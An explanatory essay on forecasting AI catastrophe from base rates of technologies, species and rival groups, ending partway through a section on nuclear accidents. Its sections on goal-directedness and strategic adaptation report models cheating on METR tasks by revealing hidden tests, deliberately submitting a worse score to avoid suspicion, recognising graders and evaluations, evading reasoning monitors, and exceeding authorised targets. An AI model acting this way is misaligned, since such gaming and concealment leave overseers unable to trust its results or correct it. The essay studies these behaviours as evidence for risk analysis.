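# Forecasting AI catastrophe from the record of technologies, organisms or rival human groups

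## What is a reference class, and why does the choice matter for AI?

Reference class forecasting estimates how likely an event is by counting how often it happened in similar past cases. Insurers apply it to drivers, and governments to railway budgets. People have also used it to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about which past cases are similar.

Two forecasters can have the same facts, and both expect AI to outperform people at nearly all paid mental work before 2100, yet disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. One looks at the big inventions of the past, such as the steam engine, electricity, aircraft and nuclear power. Some of these killed a great many people, but none came close to ending humanity, so this forecaster puts the chance well under one percent. The other looks at the large animals that lived on each continent before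 humans arrived, counts how many are now extinct, and puts the chance somewhere in the tens of percent.

In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the study reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks reading and arguing. Half were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions), and half were "concerned" specialists. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by that date at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the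 observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The groups match the imaginary pair only loosely, since "the world changes slowly" is a broader idea than a list of inventions, and the groups also differed on other things. But disputes over plain facts seem to play a small part in this debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed about 7,500 pairs of conflicting positions on existential risk from AI and traced about two thirds of the disagreements to causal claims and forecasts.

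### The outside view and the inside view

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the case at hand. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For example, if 30 of 1,000 comparable drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 3%. A forecaster who predicts from the base rate takes the outside view. A forecaster who reasons from details specific to the case, such as a driver's eyesight or how a company trained an AI system, takes the inside view.

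LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* has a homely example. Someone who can do 20% of a project per day expects to finish in five days, which is the inside view. The same person might remember finishing every earlier project just before its deadline, and this one is due in 30 days. (People now also use "outside view" more loosely than this.)

The classic argument for starting with the outside view comes from a failed forecast. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. About a year in, each member wrote down how long they thought a complete draft would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's specialist in curriculum development how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The specialist said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years,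 and judged this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took about eight years.

Although the specialist already knew the statistics, they had no effect on the specialist's own guess, or anyone else's, until somebody asked for them. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told the story in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints it. They argue more generally that people treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Given equal skill, they wrote, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate."

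Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, and the journalist Dan Gardner turned this into a working rule in their book *Superforecasting*. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes their example of guessing whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. A good forecaster starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62% (the outside view), and only then adjusts that number for what is special about the Renzettis (the inside view).

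More systematic evidence comes from project management. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The researchers checked the 59 projects that scored seven or more and found a precedent for every one in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a ten to the first installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

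*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 studies of the method. Where researchers compared it with conventional estimates, it usually did better, for instance on 420 building projects in Turkey. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch to it, perhaps because the existing estimates were already good. Some critics think that overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from optimism. If they are right, this would weaken the explanation of why the method works more than the method itself.

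It is harder to say how much of this carries over to AI. These successes come from fields with many finished cases, where hardly anyone doubts that a bridge should be compared with other bridges. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe one case that lacked these advantages. In 2004 a Swedish official needed a cost estimate for decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, which no country had done before on that scale. The official proposed using the cost risk of roads, tunnels and rail lines as a minimum and assuming that the nuclear work would be riskier. This was sensible, but the assumption was a judgement about how nuclear work differs from roadbuilding, which could not be drawn from data on road projects alone.

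### One driver, several base rates

Car insurance is a mild example of the difficulty of choosing a reference class. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses it to explain what a reference class is. An insurer might start with all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car.

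Suppose that 4% of drivers in a city crash each year, that 9% of drivers under 25 do, and that 3% of the owners of a certain small car do. A 22-year-old driver in that city who owns that car belongs to all three classes, so three correct counts give three different estimates of the driver's risk. Only 40 people may fit all three descriptions. If two of them crashed, the rate is 5%, and one more crash would make it 7.5%. The standard error of an observed frequency $p$ from $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 city drivers and about 3.4 for the 40 close matches. A narrower class fits the driver better but contains less evidence, and the data don't determine how narrow the class should be.

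This is the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it and separates two versions. The metaphysical version is a problem for anyone who believes that each event has one true probability, since different classes give the same event different probabilities. The epistemic version is the practical question of which class to use, and forecasters face it however the metaphysical version is resolved.

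AI as Normal Technology suggests that estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. The right reference class is less clear for political events. The essay quotes Tetlock on "Grexit", the possible departure of Greece from the euro in 2015, which a forecaster could class with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. In a passage on the blog Farnam Street, Tetlock and Gardner respond that uniqueness comes in degrees and that forecasters should look for comparison classes even when an event seems to have none. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is too close to unique for any class to yield a usable number.

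There are many other possible classes, including past forecasts of disaster. The blogger at Econlib dismisses forecasts of any specific major disaster because almost all such forecasts have failed. Sceptics of reference-class forecasting call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for superhuman AI, takes the objection seriously but doesn't think it defeats the method, because some classes are more plausible than others and even an unresolved dispute shows which comparisons someone has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

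### Tools, organisms and rivals

Most of the comparisons that people make for AI fall under three headings.

The tool class consists of earlier technologies and their record of accidents, misuse and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor use this class in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They object to treating it like a separate species. Their historical examples include steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies skimped on safety as long as other people suffered the consequences, until regulation changed that. A later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds a causal claim, that harm arises when people deploy a technology, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They attach no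 probabilities to these arguments. They call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced system doing enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intent) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero.

The organism class covers what happened to resident species when invasive species, pathogens or more capable species arrived. The concerned group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started from the most alarming cases, in which humans reached new continents and large mammals then disappeared. Freitas-Groff collects figures for these losses and for island birds that died out after people introduced mammals. The argument for using this class is that most worries about superhuman AI are about intelligence itself. One common theory holds that almost any intelligent agent tends to protect itself and gather resources. If so, animals and people should do it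 too, and the record can test that. However, animals die out for biological reasons that may have no counterpart in AI. The class also combines cases where the newcomer is arguably more intelligent, such as rats that eat seabirds' eggs, with cases where it isn't, such as viruses that infect a host.

The rival-agent class consists of human groups, states and organisations that plan against or bargain with one another. Its record includes wars, conquests and coups, but also treaties and long periods of profitable trade. Freitas-Groff uses a similar class of governments and corporations, reasoning that an organised group is in some sense a superintelligence compared with a single person. The figures for that class are shares of spending, employment and assets. They cover only part of the rival-agent record because they show how much power organisations end up with, but not how often one group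 destroys or subjugates another.

### Four properties of agents

The disagreement over these classes is partly about how much AI resembles an agent. The word "agent" covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Autonomy means acting for long stretches without human direction. An automatic lighthouse is autonomous in this sense because it can run for months unattended, but if its lamp fails, it will not look for another way to warn ships.

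Goal-directedness means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and finding another way to reach it when one is blocked. A car's satellite navigation does this. It picks turns because they lead to the address and recalculates when a road is closed, but it does nothing until a driver types in a destination.

A thing replicates if it makes working copies of itself that can also replicate. Examples of replication alone are hard to find. A chain letter comes close, since every copy carries the instructions for making more, but a person has to act on them. A virus copies itself without a person's direction, so it has both replication and autonomy.

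Strategic adaptation means changing behaviour in anticipation of what an opponent or overseer will do. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during it. The software had no goals, did not copy itself and left the driver in control of the car. It is a borderline example of strategic adaptation, because its engineers had anticipated the tests for it. A system that anticipates for itself probably needs a goal, such as a chess program's goal of winning, so strategic adaptation will seldom occur without goal-directedness.

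### A catastrophe of what kind?

Forecasters also have to define "catastrophe", because how useful a reference class is depends on the outcome being forecast. The word could mean an event that kills dozens of people, such as a boiler explosion or an air crash. Technologies have caused enough of these for base rates to work well. In the forecasting surveys, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. Records of boiler explosions help little in estimating the probability of an event that large.

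Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to count a collapse as existential only if world output stayed under $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed under one million, for at least a million years. Human extinction has never happened, and no forecaster could have been around to record it, so the count is zero in every human record. Other species have gone extinct, and being able to count those extinctions is a large part of the appeal of using organisms as a reference class.

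Takeover means AI systems coming to control most of the resources or decisions that humans now control, and it need not kill anyone. If AI systems ran everything while eight billion people lived comfortably under them, that would be a takeover but not an existential catastrophe under the definition Rosenberg and colleagues used. The figures on governments and corporations are relevant to takeover but not to extinction. The animal record is relevant to both, because humans drove some species extinct and also took over much of the land that others lived on.

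Surveys don't always separate these outcomes. One widely used question for AI researchers asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) later put this question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. An answer of 10% could be nearly all extinction or nearly all disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that extinction estimates can also differ because they make different assumptions about autonomy, misuse and safeguards. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Freitas-Groff works out separate figures for the first ten years of superhuman AI, the first fifty, and the invention as a whole, and the ten-year risk will generally be the smallest.

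## Which agency properties does each class cover, and which do AI systems have?

A record of past harm helps with a new case only if the new case can do harm in the same way. Steam boilers killed people by bursting, but they didn't copy themselves or behave safely only during inspections. Boiler statistics would omit part of the danger from AI systems that do such things, and statistics on invading armies would overstate the danger from AI systems that don't. Autonomy, goal-directedness, replication and strategic adaptation each add to risk in a different way, and the three classes and the AI systems of 2026 have them to very different degrees.

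### Autonomy

Autonomy adds to risk mainly because faults take longer to discover. Someone using a power saw notices a slip at once, but an agent that works alone for a week can spend six days building on a mistake it made on the first day, or doing something its user never asked for. It can also take on bigger projects, some of which are harmful.

Tools have a little autonomy. An autopilot flies a plane for hours without manual control, but it follows a routine that engineers wrote, and a pilot should be watching. Organisms have much more autonomy. A rat that reaches an island feeds, shelters and breeds for the rest of its life without instructions, and nobody can recall it. States and organisations also use their budgets to sustain themselves indefinitely.

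For AI, the best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve is

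$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a shallower curve it is smaller still.

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

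AI systems' time horizons have risen quickly. gentic.news (2026) reported that in early May 2026 leading superforecasters expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that range the same month. This was only one missed short-range forecast, but the skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues were also mostly superforecasters. In June METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

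*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on 20 November and uses far longer tasks than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about sevenfold per year.

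Faisal gives no success rate for the work week, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% figure from May. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), uses a newer 80% estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, reconstructed from their scores on a general index of capabilities. This is probably too high, because three to four hours in May, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached only six to eight hours by then.

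ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. This changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that carried over to the new tasks, for which most human times are estimates, a "work week" horizon could be anywhere from two to eleven working days.

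*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because doublings of the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability, extending the trend far into the future is risky.

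A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work, because METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured the company's coding agents on its internal research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the share was 35%, up from 13%. The success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

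The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research was probably around two hours, while on METR's tasks that same autumn it was a work week. Faisal reports that Naam finds a larger gap, with an 80% horizon on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam's essay also considers some objections, including that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

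Work that calls for judgement shows the same gap. Kinniment and colleagues had models design AI evaluations for METR to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. One model did reach "borderline above the bar", on a test where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group sets for its employees. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic had the chance to edit that summary before METR signed it off.)

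A long, harmful plan would succeed less often than the 80% rate for single tasks. If it required ten such tasks in a row, all ten would succeed about 11% of the time, assuming failures are independent and nobody repairs them. Agents do repair some of their own mistakes, so the true figure may be higher. AI systems already have more autonomy than anything in the tool class, but none has been shown in these tests to keep itself going for years in messy surroundings, as a rat or a state does.

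### Goal-directedness

Goal-directedness makes safeguards less dependable, because an agent blocked on one route looks for another. A wall that stops a rolling stone for good only delays a burglar. Goal-directedness also makes failures systematic. A worn machine part causes accidents at random, while an agent with the wrong goal causes the same kind of harm repeatedly and gets better at it as it becomes more capable. On the other hand, people can bargain with a party that has goals, by offering it something it wants or threatening something it values.

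The tool class shows hardly any goal pursuit, since a tool's user chooses the goal. Among organisms, rats and humans pursue food and find ways around obstacles, but viruses and invasive plants don't. A base rate that pools them is therefore of little use for estimating how much goal pursuit contributes to harm. States, armies and companies do pursue goals, although their members often disagree about what the goals are.

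An AI agent that finishes a week-long programming task must be goal-directed in some sense, but it is harder to tell which goal it has. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the scoring rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study from Apollo Research and OpenAI.

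The researchers worked with models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and the training strengthens whatever scored well. They took two copies of one model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a situation in which they could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Any difference in their behavior must come from what they learned from the documents about the preferences of the grader and the leadership.

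The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so the test couldn't show which party a model was trying to please. The researchers also checked the final method on three models, each deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

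They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers generally compare such rates in log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

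$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

For the late version this comes to about 4.2, so the odds of a broken promise were 68 times as high under one set of documents as under the other. For the early version it is about 0.7, so the odds were about twice as high.

The same pattern appeared in trivial choices of programming style, where there is no right answer. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 leaned further towards whatever the documents said the grader liked. When the documents instead described a conflict between what users and leadership preferred, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little over the training run. Training a model to cheat on tests can also produce the trait. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

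These were unreleased research versions, and the researchers limit their claims to the coding settings they tested. Still, the result closely fits the first half of the definition of goal-directedness. The model's action depended on which outcome the action would lead to, and its developers had not chosen that outcome.

The other half, finding a new route when one is blocked, is clearest when models cheat. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal parts of a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours by counting such attempts as failures, but the estimate would have exceeded 270 hours if they had counted as successes. Much of the model's success on the longest tasks therefore came from cheating.

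At least one newer model seems to do this much less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

OpenAI released both models in 2026, so even "OpenAI's models of 2026" is a poor reference class for this behaviour. How a company trains a model may matter a lot, which is encouraging, but it also means that one model's good record is weak evidence about the others.

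### Replication

A faulty machine causes one accident at a time, but if it can copy itself, someone has to find and stop every copy. Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads with $R$, the average number of new cases that each case produces. An outbreak grows if $R$ is above one and dies out if it is below one. For a self-copying program, one could write $R = ap$, where $a$ is the number of times each copy tries to copy itself before somebody shuts it down and $p$ is the chance that an attempt works. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would need more than ten attempts per copy to spread. Defenders can lower $R$ by shutting copies down sooner or by making each attempt less likely to work.

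Organisms are the obvious class to study for replication. Rival groups replicate slowly and imperfectly, by recruiting members or founding colonies, and a colony may later turn against the state that founded it. Tools don't replicate, except for computer worms, which spread between machines without anyone's help but have no goals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench* (2025) to measure how close AI agents were to being able to replicate themselves. It split this ability into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), getting a copy running on another machine, and keeping it running there. The institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Anthropic's Claude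 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. Models did worst at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

Those scores are generous, because they count a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 6.7% of them has a 50% chance of solving the task. Allowing ten tries makes sense for a safety test, since an escaping system might get many, but the scores don't show that the model usually succeeded. In December 2025 the institute reported success rates above 60% for two newer models on its replication tests. It had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

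All these models are at least a year old, and current models would score much higher if their ability to replicate has improved as fast as their ability at other computer tasks. The tests also measure only something like $p$. A good estimate of $R$ would also require knowing how long a copy would survive once cloud providers and developers were looking for it, which the tests don't measure. Forecasters on both sides have named replication as a question whose answer could change their minds.

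People routinely copy AI systems. A company can run thousands of instances of one model, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose developer has published the weights. This isn't replication as defined here, because the system doesn't copy itself, but it produces many identical agents without any of them having to escape. If copies vary and compete, selection can also act on them, and the argument that selection will favour selfish AI systems starts from this premise.

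### Strategic adaptation

Strategic adaptation undermines the evidence people use to judge the other three properties. If a system behaves well because it expects an inspection, the inspector learns only how it behaves during inspections. Strategic adaptation also makes past frequencies a less reliable guide to the future, because a sensible opponent will try a different kind of attack once defenders have prepared for the kind they have seen before.

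Pathogens adapt without anticipation, so their adaptation isn't strategic, though it can look strategic. Doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s, and within a few years resistant staphylococcus bacteria were common in hospitals. A few bacteria had happened to survive the drug, and their descendants replaced the rest.

Adaptation by natural selection and adaptation by foresight also leave different records. With selection, the response comes after the countermeasure. A new drug works at first, then resistance spreads at a measurable rate, and the same happens with the next drug. Forecasters can learn a good deal from such a series.

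An agent with foresight can respond before a measure is introduced, or hide its response from it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force. In the 1920s the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, out of sight of Allied inspectors, and a count of military aircraft inside Germany would have missed this. A forecaster can't tell from a count of quiet years whether a state had no hostile plans, was deterred by its neighbours, or was preparing for war.

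Humans are the main case of foresight in the organism class. People who reached a new continent could plan a hunt, and the large animals they hunted had never met anything that could. Only the humans had foresight in these cases, whereas both sides can plan in wars between states, which is one reason to expect the outcomes to differ.

AI systems seem to combine selection and foresight. Reinforcement learning resembles selection because it keeps whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone intended the result. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different tasks. Selection would then be favouring a kind of foresight.

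Developers have found direct evidence that models recognise graders and tests, and they report several examples in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Højmark and colleagues collect some of these examples. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was tracking a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

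OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized tests of reward-seeking. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user. This is partly why the researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

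The researchers hand-picked those last examples, and most of the behaviour above took place within a single task. Recognising a test is much less than what the German army did, which took years of concealment and the cooperation of many people. Nobody has measured anything like that in an AI system. But even a model's ability to recognise tests makes its other results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised target, which could mean that it is much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, or partly that it is better at noticing such tests. We can't tell which from the score alone, although methods like contrastive training could help.

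### What none of the classes has

AI also has features that no agent in these classes has. The people at risk build and train it, it depends on their chips and electricity, and they can copy it exactly, including its skills. Ordinary software shares most of these features, but it doesn't pursue goals of its own.

Being able to build and train the agent should lower the risk. AI developers can choose what to train for, test a system for months before releasing it, look inside it and change what they don't like. The animals that humans wiped out couldn't shape what humans wanted, and states can't design their enemies' leadership. Dog breeding is the nearest precedent. It turned a dangerous predator into a mostly safe companion, but it took thousands of years, and breeders couldn't look inside a wolf's mind.

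How reassuring it is that people make AI systems depends on whether training instils the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a well-aligned model and a reward-seeking one can look the same throughout training. Punishing bad behaviour may then only teach the reward-seeking model what gets checked and where. Developers are also handing some of the work of building AI to AI systems. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. As AI systems do more of this work, the fact that people made them becomes less reassuring.

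AI systems depend on chips and power that humans control, which lowers the risk. The largest models run on specialised hardware in data centres that companies own and national grids power, so people can switch them off. A rat on an island needs nothing that humans control, and a hostile army with its own farms and factories needs nothing that its enemy controls. The protection weakens if AI systems can obtain computing power for themselves (an ability RepliBench tests), if smaller models that run on ordinary machines become more capable, or if hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

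Exact copying mostly raises the risk. Training a surgeon or a general takes decades, and the skill is lost when the person dies. A young animal inherits genes but has to learn to hunt. Every copy of an AI system immediately has whatever the original learned, so a dangerous ability can spread from one instance to a million as fast as the hardware allows. Copies also share flaws, so if one model runs on half the computers in a country, a situation that makes it misbehave could affect all of them at once. Human organisations usually fail one at a time.

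Copying helps the people who test these systems, because what they learn from one copy applies to all the others, and so does any repair. Copying also allows experiments that are impossible with a state or an animal. The reward-seeking study depended on giving two copies of one model opposite beliefs and comparing what they did.

Forecasts based on the histories of invasive species and wars probably overstate the danger from AI by leaving out human control over training and power, and understate it by leaving out copying. Nobody knows which error is larger. The table shows what each class covers, alongside the measurements of AI.

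| Property | Tool class | Organism class | Rival-agent class | AI systems, by the latest measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Hours or months, within a fixed routine | Lifelong, with no instructions | Indefinite, with their own budgets | About a work week of human effort on checkable computer tasks, but far less on real work |
| Goal-directedness | Almost none, since the user supplies the goal | Strong in animals, absent in viruses and plants | Strong, though members disagree about aims | Present. Some models pursue the grader's approval over the developers' intent, and in a test of exceeding an authorised target two OpenAI models did so 48% and 0% of the time |
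| Replication | None, apart from computer worms | Built in and often fast, but learned skills don't carry over | Slow and imperfect, through recruits and colonies | Many of the component steps in 2025 tests, with no unprompted attempts seen |
| Strategic adaptation | None of its own | By natural selection in pathogens, by foresight mainly in humans | By foresight, over years and on both sides | Recognises some tests and graders and adjusts to them, mostly within a single task |

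## What does the safety history of technologies predict?

Tools lack most of the properties that worry people about AI, but their accidents are the best documented of any class. The records often show the same pattern. A new machine kills people, investigators find out why, and lawmakers, insurers and courts then make it expensive to ignore the findings. After that the accident rate falls, sometimes for decades.

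### Boilers and airliners

American steamboats ran on high-pressure boilers, which could burst if an engineer let the water run low or held the safety valve shut in a race. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents reported to Congress that 233 steamboat explosions since 1816 had killed about 2,560 people, an average of 11 per explosion.

At first engineers disagreed about why steamboat boilers exploded, and some blamed explosive gases forming inside them. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, ran federally funded experiments and traced most explosions to ordinary causes such as excess pressure, low water and poor construction. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838. A much stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers and pilots, and deaths fell in the following years.

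In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi. The boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers, mostly soldiers on their way home from prison camps, and at least 1,100 people died. The explosion came 13 years after the strong law and killed almost half as many people as all 233 explosions on the earlier tally.

Boilers on land took longer to improve. From 1866 a Hartford company insured them and inspected them, because it would have to pay if one exploded. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people. Ten years later American mechanical engineers published a common construction standard, which states gradually wrote into law.

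Aviation has much better numbers, because airlines record how many people fly. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding was one in 350,000 worldwide in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years.

Much of this came from studying wreckage. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in early 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal split. Designers everywhere then knew to guard against fatigue in pressurised cabins. Regulators also added layers of rules. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, the US aviation regulator approves each new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land.

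Accidents do not automatically make a technology safer. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed because software that relied on a single sensor kept pushing its nose down. Regulators let the model keep flying, and a second one crashed for the same reason five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Trial and error made these machines safer because each accident left plenty of people alive to investigate it, and it was obvious which machine had failed. The causes, such as metal fatigue, also stayed the same as engineers learned to understand and design against them.

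### Reactors and the rare worst case

Nuclear power followed the same course at first. After operators lost control of a small experimental reactor in Idaho in the 1950s, designers adopted the rule that a reactor must tend to slow down as its power rises. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England led designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators began training on full simulators of their control rooms.

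To find out how well this had worked, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and put a dollar cost on each, counting every death as $6 million. Accidents that cost over $20 million became rarer per reactor from the 1970s, and after Chernobyl the rate settled at two or three a year per thousand reactors. That is about one a year worldwide. The typical accident also became cheaper, with the median loss among these larger accidents falling from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. (Some of that drop may come from better reporting of small accidents.)

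The worst accidents didn't improve in the same way. Since 1980 the losses have followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x > u$$

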